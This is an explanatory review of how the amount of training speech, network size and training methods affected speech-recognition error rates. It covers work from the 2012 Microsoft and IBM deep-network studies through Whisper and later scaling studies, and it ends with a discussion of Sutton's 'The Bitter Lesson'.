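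The Microsoft papers report that deep neural networks reduced errors by about a third with 309 hours of training data and about a quarter with 2,000. The second reduction was smaller because of a stronger baseline, not because GMMs were catching up as data increased. The 2,000-hour GMM system had discriminatively trained features (fMPE), and the 309-hour one did not. Adding fMPE lowered the larger GMM system's error rate from 23.0% to 20.5% on the Fisher calls. Chen and colleagues point out that without fMPE, the reduction with 2,000 hours was again about a third.

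### A lead that shrank at IBM

IBM's comparison of standard and deep-network features on broadcast news gives the clearest case of a lead that shrank, because the researchers ran it with 430 hours of speech as well as with 50. At every stage of refinement, the lead of the system with deep-network features was smaller on the larger training set:

| Stage of the GMM system | Lead, 50 hours | Lead, 430 hours |
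|---|---|---|
| Speaker-adapted features | 17% | 13% |
| + discriminative training of the features | 8% | 6% |
| + discriminative training of the model | 8% | 4% |
| + MLLR adaptation | 7% | 3% |

In the last row, the network's features reduced word error by 1.3 points with 50 hours of training data and by 0.5 points with 430 hours (from 16.0% to 15.5%). The exponent b was about 0.07 for the standard system and 0.06 for the one with deep-network features.

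This does not necessarily mean that deep networks make poor use of large training sets. IBM enlarged its GMM systems as the training data grew, from 2,220 senones and 50,000 Gaussians to 6,000 senones and 150,000 Gaussians, but it seems to have kept the network at six layers of 1,024 units and 384 outputs. The network had roughly 6 million weights, so 430 hours of speech provided about 26 labelled frames per weight, compared with 2.5 for Microsoft's Switchboard network. It was probably too small to learn much more from the extra speech. IBM also used the network to produce features for a GMM system, which may limit how much a better network improves the transcript.

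The joint review nevertheless predicted that the gap between networks and GMMs would keep increasing for some time, because researchers were probably not yet using the best kinds of units, architectures or training methods. It did not claim that more speech would favour networks. It did argue that networks need less data to reach the same performance. Microsoft's results support this, since its Switchboard network matched a GMM system trained on more than six times as much speech. But a model that needs less data does not necessarily gain more when data is added. It could have its largest lead on small training sets, which is the pattern in IBM's results.

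### Room for larger networks

A network that stays the same size will stop benefiting from extra speech at some point, as IBM's may have done. Whether larger networks could use more speech is therefore part of the same question, and Li and colleagues tested one form of it by varying the number of senones on the 309 hours of Switchboard. The groups had so far given their networks whatever number suited the GMM system. Li and colleagues saw no reason why the best number should be the same for both models, and trained each with seven different numbers, of which these are five:

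| Senones | GMM, Hub5'00 | Network, Hub5'00 | GMM, Fisher calls | Network, Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 26.2% | 17.2% | 29.9% | 19.8% |
| 11,000 | 26.1% | 17.1% | 30.3% | 19.5% |
| 18,000 | 26.1% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| 27,000 | 26.5% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 19.4% |
| 32,000 | 27.5% | 16.4% | 32.2% | 19.5% |

On Hub5'00, the GMM system reached its lowest error rate at 11,000 senones and the network at 27,000. Li and colleagues conclude that a network can use at least twice as many senones as a GMM system. The Fisher calls only partly support this, because the network gained nothing there beyond 18,000 senones. Hub5'00 was also the group's development set, so some of the network's gain there between 18,000 and 27,000 may be luck. On both tests, very large numbers of senones did the network little or no harm, while the GMM system made 5–8% more errors with 32,000 senones than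 with 9,000.

The difference probably comes from how many frames help to set each senone's parameters. With 309 hours of speech and 32,000 senones, a senone has about 3,500 frames of its own on average, and in maximum-likelihood training of a GMM only those frames shape its bell curves. In the network, the derivative at an output is never exactly zero, so every frame adjusts the weights of every senone. The number of added parameters does not explain the difference, because it was similar in both models. At 32,000 senones, each new GMM state had about 1,900 parameters for its 24 bell curves, and each new network output had 2,049.

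There are faint signs that larger networks helped more when trained on more speech. With 309 hours, increasing the number of senones from 18,000 to 32,000 lowered the error rate by 0.3 points on Hub5'00 but raised it by 0.2 on the Fisher calls. With 2,000 hours, the same change lowered it by 0.3 points on both. Widening the hidden layers from 2,048 units to 3,072 lowered the Hub5'00 rate by only about 0.2 points in a five-layer network trained on 309 hours. In a seven-layer network trained on 2,000 hours, it lowered the rate by 0.5 points on Hub5'00 and 0.4 on the Fisher calls. These are small differences between single training runs, but none of the gains shrank with more speech.

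Together, the extra speech, senones and units enlarged the Microsoft network from 45 million weights to 157 million and cut its error rate on the Fisher calls from 19.8% to 15.6%. The extra speech accounts for about 3 or 3.5 points of that 4.2-point drop, depending on how one counts the effect of realignment.

### Two months on one processor

The Bing team needed four days on one graphics processor to train a network on 24 hours of speech. They guessed that 2,000 hours would take about 50 days, because a larger training set needs fewer passes. The forecast was a good one. Chen and colleagues list the training times on a single, newer processor:

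| Training speech | Units per hidden layer | Senones | Training time | Error on the Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 hours | 2,048 | 9,304 | 5.4 days | 19.8% |
| 309 hours | 2,048 | 32,000 | 11.5 days | 19.5% |
| 309 hours, realigned labels | 2,048 | 32,000 | 19.8 days | 18.9% |
| 2,000 hours | 2,048 | 32,000 | 39.1 days | 16.0% |
| 2,000 hours | 3,072 | 32,000 | 58.8 days | 15.6% |

The last network took eleven times as long to train as the first and made 21% fewer errors. Training on six and a half times as much speech took only about three and a half times as long, so the network needed fewer passes through the data, as the Bing team had expected.

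Google's training times were similar. For Voice Input, a full pass through the speech took about 13 days. Jaitly and colleagues describe six passes through about a third of the speech and four through all of it, which would take about 80 days, though another passage in their paper mentions only one and a quarter passes of fine-tuning, or about 17 days. They could in principle have measured the effect of more data by testing the network before and after adding the other two-thirds, but they report only the final result.

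Training times like these are probably the main reason so little evidence exists. Researchers had studied older, shallow networks more systematically. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan set out to measure how training time, word error rate, training-set size and network size depend on each other. Their networks had one large hidden layer, took in nine frames of broadcast news speech at a time and predicted 54 kinds of phone. Li and colleagues could not do anything like that with 2,000 hours, because repeating their seven-network comparison of senone numbers would have taken about six months on one processor. Instead, they chose the size of the large network by extrapolating from the 309-hour results, using the growth of the best GMM systems as a guide, so nobody knows whether 32,000 senones and 3,072 units were the best choice for that much speech.

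### Why more machines did not help

GMM training spreads easily over hundreds of servers, but backpropagation changes all the weights after each minibatch. Chen and colleagues calculate how much data several servers would have to exchange to share a minibatch of up to about 1,000 frames. For a network with 100 million weights, each server would have to send 400 megabytes of derivatives and receive 400 megabytes of new weights before the next minibatch could start. The minibatch itself holds only about 2 megabytes of sound features, and one processor can process it in half a second.

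Larger minibatches let the servers communicate less often, but they also mean fewer changes to the weights per hour of speech. Chen and colleagues found that this hurt accuracy, especially early in training. Smaller minibatches didn't hurt accuracy, even when they held a single frame, but they were inefficient on the graphics processor, which needs to handle many frames at once. Sizes between 256 and 1,024 gave the best compromise. Treating each utterance as a minibatch, as some other groups did, raised the error rate by 1.4 points because the frames within an utterance are so similar.

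Chen and colleagues did not try to use hundreds of servers and aimed at the two or four graphics processors that fit into one. They compared three ways of dividing the work among four processors by how much data the processors would have to exchange for each minibatch of 1,024 frames:

| Method | What each processor holds | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the speech | A copy of the whole network | 1,116 MB |
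| Striping | A slice of every layer | 360 MB |
| Pipelining | A few complete layers | 56 MB |

In a pipeline, the first processor computes the lower layers for one minibatch, passes the results to the next processor, and immediately starts on the following minibatch. All the processors stay busy, and they only exchange the outputs and derivatives at the boundaries between them. The disadvantage is that by the time the derivatives for a minibatch reach the lowest layer, that layer has already processed several newer minibatches with its old weights.

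Chen and colleagues had reason to hope that delayed weight updates would not matter much. Ordinary minibatch training already has a similar delay, since the last frame of a 1,024-frame minibatch is processed with weights that are 1,023 frames out of date. To test how much delay the network could tolerate, they simulated the worst case, in which every layer had its own processor and the lowest layer received its corrections 13 minibatches late. With minibatches of 256 frames, the error rate on Hub5'00 was 17.2% instead of 17.1%. With 512 frames it was 17.4%, and with 1,024 the training diverged.

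The delays were shorter on real hardware with fewer processors. Two processors trained the network up to 1.9 times as fast as one. Four processors were at first little faster than two, because the output layer has 4.5 times as many weights as a hidden layer and delayed the layers below it. Chen and colleagues then split the output layer into stripes across two of the processors and put the lower layers on the other two. This made training 3.3 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. At that speed, a 59-day training run would take about 18 days. The method came too late for the MAVIS network, which had already trained for two months on one processor.

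*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, Google's software for training networks on thousands of ordinary processor cores. One test used a speech network with four hidden layers of 2,560 units, 8,192 outputs and about 42 million weights, trained on 1.1 billion frames, or roughly 3,000 hours of audio. Dividing this network among eight machines made training only 2.2 times as fast as on one, and adding more machines slowed it down because they spent too much time communicating.

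The larger gain came from training many copies of the network at once. In Dean and colleagues' Downpour method, each copy trains on its own share of the speech. It fetches the current weights from a central store, computes the derivatives for one minibatch, sends them back, and continues without waiting for the other copies. Its weights are therefore almost always slightly out of date, as in Chen and colleagues' pipeline, but here the delays are irregular and many copies change the same weights. Dean and colleagues say there was little theoretical basis for expecting this to be safe for a deep network.

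Two precautions made it work. They trained a single copy for about ten hours before starting the others, and they gave each weight its own learning rate, using a method called Adagrad:

η_i = γ / √(Σ Δw_i²)

Here Δw_i is a derivative that weight i has received, the sum covers all those received so far, and γ is the same for every weight. A weight that has received derivatives of 3 and 4 gets a learning rate of γ / 5. Weights with large or erratic derivatives therefore soon take smaller steps, which probably limits conflicting changes from the different copies. With 200 copies, the speech network took less than a tenth of the time it needed on a graphics processor to reach the same accuracy. This comparison of speed ignored cost, and the fastest arrangement used far more hardware. Distributed training later became standard for large acoustic models, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in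 *Distributed Training of Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, call it key to training them.

DistBelief made it practical to train on thousands of hours of speech, but Dean and colleagues didn't test in their 2012 paper whether this reduces recognition errors. They trained the speech network on one amount of speech and measured the share of frames it classified correctly, but reported no word error rates. They write that more training examples, more parameters or both can "drastically improve" a network's accuracy, but the three studies they cite for this are about handwritten digits, learning features without labels, and optimisation methods, not speech.

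## What did later experiments with far more speech find?

From 2014 on, researchers systematically varied the amount of training speech, using up to 681,000 hours. In nearly all their experiments, errors fell as the amount of speech increased. How fast they fell depended mainly on whether the network also grew and whether the new speech differed from the old. Only the earliest of these studies included a GMM system, so the rest don't show whether the networks' lead over GMMs grows with more data.

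### Larger networks on 300 and 2,100 hours

Maas and colleagues trained five-layer networks of different sizes on the 300 hours of Switchboard, then on about 2,100 hours of Switchboard and Fisher calls. The word error rates below are for both halves of Hub5'00, including the harder CallHome calls:

| Acoustic model | 300 hours | 2,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GMM system | 29.0% | 26.9% |
| Network, 36 million weights | 21.2% | 20.6% |
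| Network, 100 million weights | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Network, 200 million weights | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Network, 400 million weights | not tested | 19.1% |

With 300 hours of training speech, the largest network mostly memorised the data. Its error rate on that speech was 11.6%, against 17.5% for the smallest network, but it did hardly any better than the smallest on the test calls. With 2,100 hours, every increase in network size helped, though by less each time.

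The smallest network's lead over the GMM system shrank from 27% to 23% with more training speech. The largest network led by 29% on 2,100 hours, so keeping the advantage required a larger network. The two GMM systems had different recipes, and the Fisher transcripts were slightly less accurate, so differences of a few points are not conclusive.

Depth still mattered more than the number of weights. When trained on 2,100 hours of speech, a network with one hidden layer and 200 million weights had an error rate of 24.3%, while one with three hidden layers and 36 million weights had 21.4%. Seven layers did no better than five.

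### From 120 hours to 12,000

In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese company Baidu built a network that turned sound directly into letters, without senones or an HMM. They trained one version, with 68 million weights, on random samples of their 12,000 hours of English and tested it on 2,048 utterances, most of them read aloud. The last column gives the average share of errors removed by each doubling of the training speech since the row above.

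| Hours | Word error rate | Removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | – |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 20% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 16% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 11% |

Microsoft's 2012 network had gained only 3–6% with each doubling of training speech between 309 and 2,000 hours. The two rates come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable.

Amodei and colleagues describe their results as a power law in which ten times as much speech removes about 40% of the errors. That fits the increase from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but the first tenfold increase removed 53%. The network's fixed size may explain some of the slowdown. In a separate test with all the speech, similar networks had error rates of 10.6% with 18 million weights, 9.1% with 38 million and 7.7% with 100 million.

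*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), also from Baidu, avoided this problem by looking for the best network size for each amount of speech. It used up to 11,940 hours and two designs, Deep Speech 2 and a network that learns which part of the recording to attend to for each letter. Errors followed the same power law for both, with an exponent of 0.299, so doubling the speech removed 19% of the errors and a tenfold increase halved them. Networks that were too small stopped improving, one with 1.7 million weights at around 170 hours and one with 6 million at around 860.

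They measured letter errors rather than word errors and used no language model. Leaving out the language model probably made the curve steeper, because a language model corrects some of the mistakes that more speech would also remove. In all four fields they studied, including translation and image recognition, better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper, much as replacing the GMM had done in Microsoft's 2012 comparison.

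### A floor under the curve

A power law implies that errors approach zero with enough data. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, fitted a formula with a lower limit instead. At Amazon, they trained 21 networks on between 134 and 23,000 hours of commands and questions that people had spoken to devices at home. The networks had no transcripts and learned to predict the next frames of sound from the earlier ones. The prediction error L depended on the number of weights N and the hours of speech D:

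L(N, D) = [ L_∞^(1/α) + (N_C / N)^(α_N/α) + (D_C / D)^(α_D/α) ]^α

Here L_∞ is the error that no amount of data or weights can remove, and the other constants come from fitting the curve. Because α is only 0.0136, the formula roughly equals the largest of three limits, one set by the task, one by the network's size and one by the amount of speech.

With the fitted constants, the speech limit is 0.337 at 134 hours and 0.324 at 1,000 hours, and it reaches the floor of 0.316 at about 3,800 hours. Above that amount, the formula predicts almost no gain from more speech of the same kind. Even with less speech, a 5% reduction in loss required 14 times as much. But Droppo and Elibol did not measure word errors, and they left the link between their loss and recognition accuracy to future work. A network could learn a lot about words while its prediction of the next frame barely improves.

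### Up to 681,000 hours

OpenAI researchers extended the range much further with Whisper, a recogniser trained on recordings and transcripts in many languages. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), they trained a medium-sized version on six different amounts of this speech. The English word error rates are averages over 12 test sets, and the last two columns cover the other languages.

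| Hours, all languages | English error | Removed per doubling | Multilingual error | Removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | – | 92.4% | – |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 36% | 72.7% | 21% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 27% | 56.6% | 22% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 15% | 45.0% | 20% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 11% | 36.4% | 19% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 3% | 29.2% | 6% |

The English gains shrank with each increase in training speech, and the last increase, to 12.5 times as much, lowered the error rate by only one point. The multilingual results followed a power law up to 54,000 hours.

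OpenAI's researchers offered two explanations. The network may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to use so much speech, or English recognition may have been approaching human accuracy. On 25 recordings, professional transcribers were only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper.

Later work partly supports the idea that the network was too small. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the speech fixed and enlarged their networks from 0.25 billion to 9 billion weights, which lowered the average error rate on six English tests from 12.1% to 6.3%. They also trained networks of one billion weights on 11,250 to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. Results for Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving between 22,500 and 180,000 hours, all from the same mixture of sources, but improved a lot when the next 180,000 hours came from a new source. Chen and colleagues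 conclude that more data without more variety soon stops helping. The Baidu team had suspected this ten years earlier but could not test it.

More speech can raise the error rate if the transcripts are bad. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, collected English recordings from the internet and trained the same small network on different selections. Trained on 2.0 million hours, it had an average error rate of 37.2%. They then removed transcripts with repeated lines or mostly capital letters, which are signs of machine-made captions. Trained on the remaining 1.1 million hours, the network had an error rate of 21.9%.

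For languages with little transcribed speech, the gains from more data are still large. Most researchers now take a network already trained on many languages and train it further on the new one. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), the word error rate for Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, was 12.5% with 50 hours of speech, 9.8% with 200 and 7.7% with 1,000. Doubling the speech from 50 to 100 hours removed 13% of the errors, and doubling it from 500 to 1,000 removed 7%.

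*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) covers much smaller amounts of speech, from about 2 to 8 hours spread over 50 languages. One version of Whisper got 32.3% of characters wrong with 2 hours, 26.7% with 4 and 22.4% with 8. The second doubling removed fewer percentage points than the first, but the relative reductions were almost equal, at 17% and 16%, as a power law predicts.

*Monsoon* (2026) continued training Whisper on 1,000, 2,000 and about 3,500 hours of spontaneous speech in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Going from 1,000 hours to the full set removed 11–14% of the errors on one group of tests and 21–25% on another. In every case, error rates were still falling when training reached the full set.

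### Switchboard after 2012

In 2012, a Microsoft network trained on 2,000 hours of speech had a word error rate of 15.2% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. Microsoft combined several networks to reach 6.2% in September 2016 (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*). A month later the group reported 5.8%, just below the 5.9% it measured for professional transcribers (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*).

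IBM disputed the claim of human parity. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, ran listening tests and found that people might be considerably more accurate than the claim assumed. Their system had a word error rate of 5.5%, but 10.3% on CallHome, where they called parity "a distant dream". Microsoft reached 5.1% that August (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*).

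Almost everything else changed along with the amount of speech, so these falls do not measure the effect of more speech alone. The newer acoustic models included convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across time and frequency, and recurrent networks, which carry information forward from frame to frame. Neural language models rescored the candidate sentences. In Microsoft's system of September 2016, using these language models and combining several recognisers together gave a 20% improvement.

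The amount of speech changed much less than the error rate. In 2015 Saon and colleagues reported that up to 2,300 hours of this kind of conversation were publicly available, little more than Microsoft had used in 2012. In *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model* (2020), Tüske, Saon and colleagues reached a word error rate of 4.7% with 2,000 hours and no outside data. That was 69% fewer errors than Microsoft's system made with the same number of hours in 2012, so better models and training methods account for most of the fall.

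Tüske and colleagues had an error rate of 6.4% with 300 hours of speech, so the larger set removed 27% of the errors. They wrote that "nothing is more useful than more data". In 2012, nearly the same increase in data had removed only 9% of errors for Microsoft's network. One likely reason is that the newer network had no pronunciation dictionary and had to learn spelling and pronunciation from the transcribed speech. The larger set probably also gave its language model more text.

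By 2022 the best published word error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered the record for a research system to 2.3%. Nearly half of the errors in the earlier figure had therefore come from the benchmark's transcripts and scoring rules.

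General-purpose recognisers do much worse on Switchboard than systems built for it. Ngo and colleagues report word error rates of 13.2% for Whisper large-v3 and 11.7% for the best of their own models, with simpler decoding and different scoring rules. A record on one collection of calls is therefore weak evidence of a recogniser's accuracy elsewhere. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compares more than 60 models on 11 datasets for this reason. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best current system gets about 2% of words wrong on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

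### Speech recognition in "The Bitter Lesson"

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton used speech recognition as one of his main examples in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, and that general methods using more computation keep overtaking those systems. He called the effort to copy human thinking "a colossal waste of researcher's time". In speech, statistical methods based on HMMs beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning then relied even less on human knowledge and used more computation and "huge training sets".

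The experiments of 2010–2012 support part of this account. The deep networks needed graphics processors to be practical, and they made several hand-designed steps, such as the correction for vocal tract length, nearly useless. But the early training sets were not huge. The one for Bing, for example, had 24 hours of speech.

The networks also kept the HMM, the pronunciation dictionary, and the senones and frame labels of a GMM system. On Bing, the senones brought the largest single gain. This dependence lasted for years. Maas and colleagues still took their senones and labels from a GMM system in 2014, IBM credited a strong GMM system with helping its 2015 result, and Microsoft's 2017 system still combined its networks' scores senone by senone.

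The HMM is a weak counterexample, since Sutton counts it as a victory for statistics. The phones and the dictionary are better ones because linguists wrote them. Senones lie in between because a program grouped the states by fitting the data, but chose from phonetic questions that people had prepared.

Defenders of Sutton can reply that these parts were temporary. Deep Speech 2 did without frame labels by using connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step the network outputs a letter or a blank, and a fixed rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Over three steps, five sequences produce the word "at": a-a-t, a-t-t, blank-a-t, a-blank-t and a-t-blank. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "t" 0.3 and the blank 0.2 at every step. The five sequences have probabilities of 0.075, 0.045, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03. Their sum is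 0.21, and training raises it. Nobody has to decide in advance which frame belongs to which sound, so the method needs neither a GMM system nor a dictionary.

An end-to-end system of this kind eventually beat Microsoft's 2017 record on Switchboard too, nine years after the first deep-network results on the task. Tüske and colleagues built it without a pronunciation dictionary. With only 300 hours of speech, they reached a word error rate of 6.4%, although they mention a common belief that such systems needed at least a thousand hours to compete with hybrids. That belief would support Sutton's emphasis on large training sets. They credit their result to careful regularisation, which limits overfitting, and artificially varied copies of the training speech, so better training methods had replaced some of the need for data.

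End-to-end systems also still include parts designed by people. Deep Speech 2 used a separate language model, and its engineers built a filter to remove badly transcribed recordings, much as Ngo and colleagues later did. The OWLS networks of 2025 take in a new frame every 10 milliseconds, as recognisers did in 2009. Each frame contains the energies in 80 frequency bands on the mel scale, which people designed to approximate human hearing.
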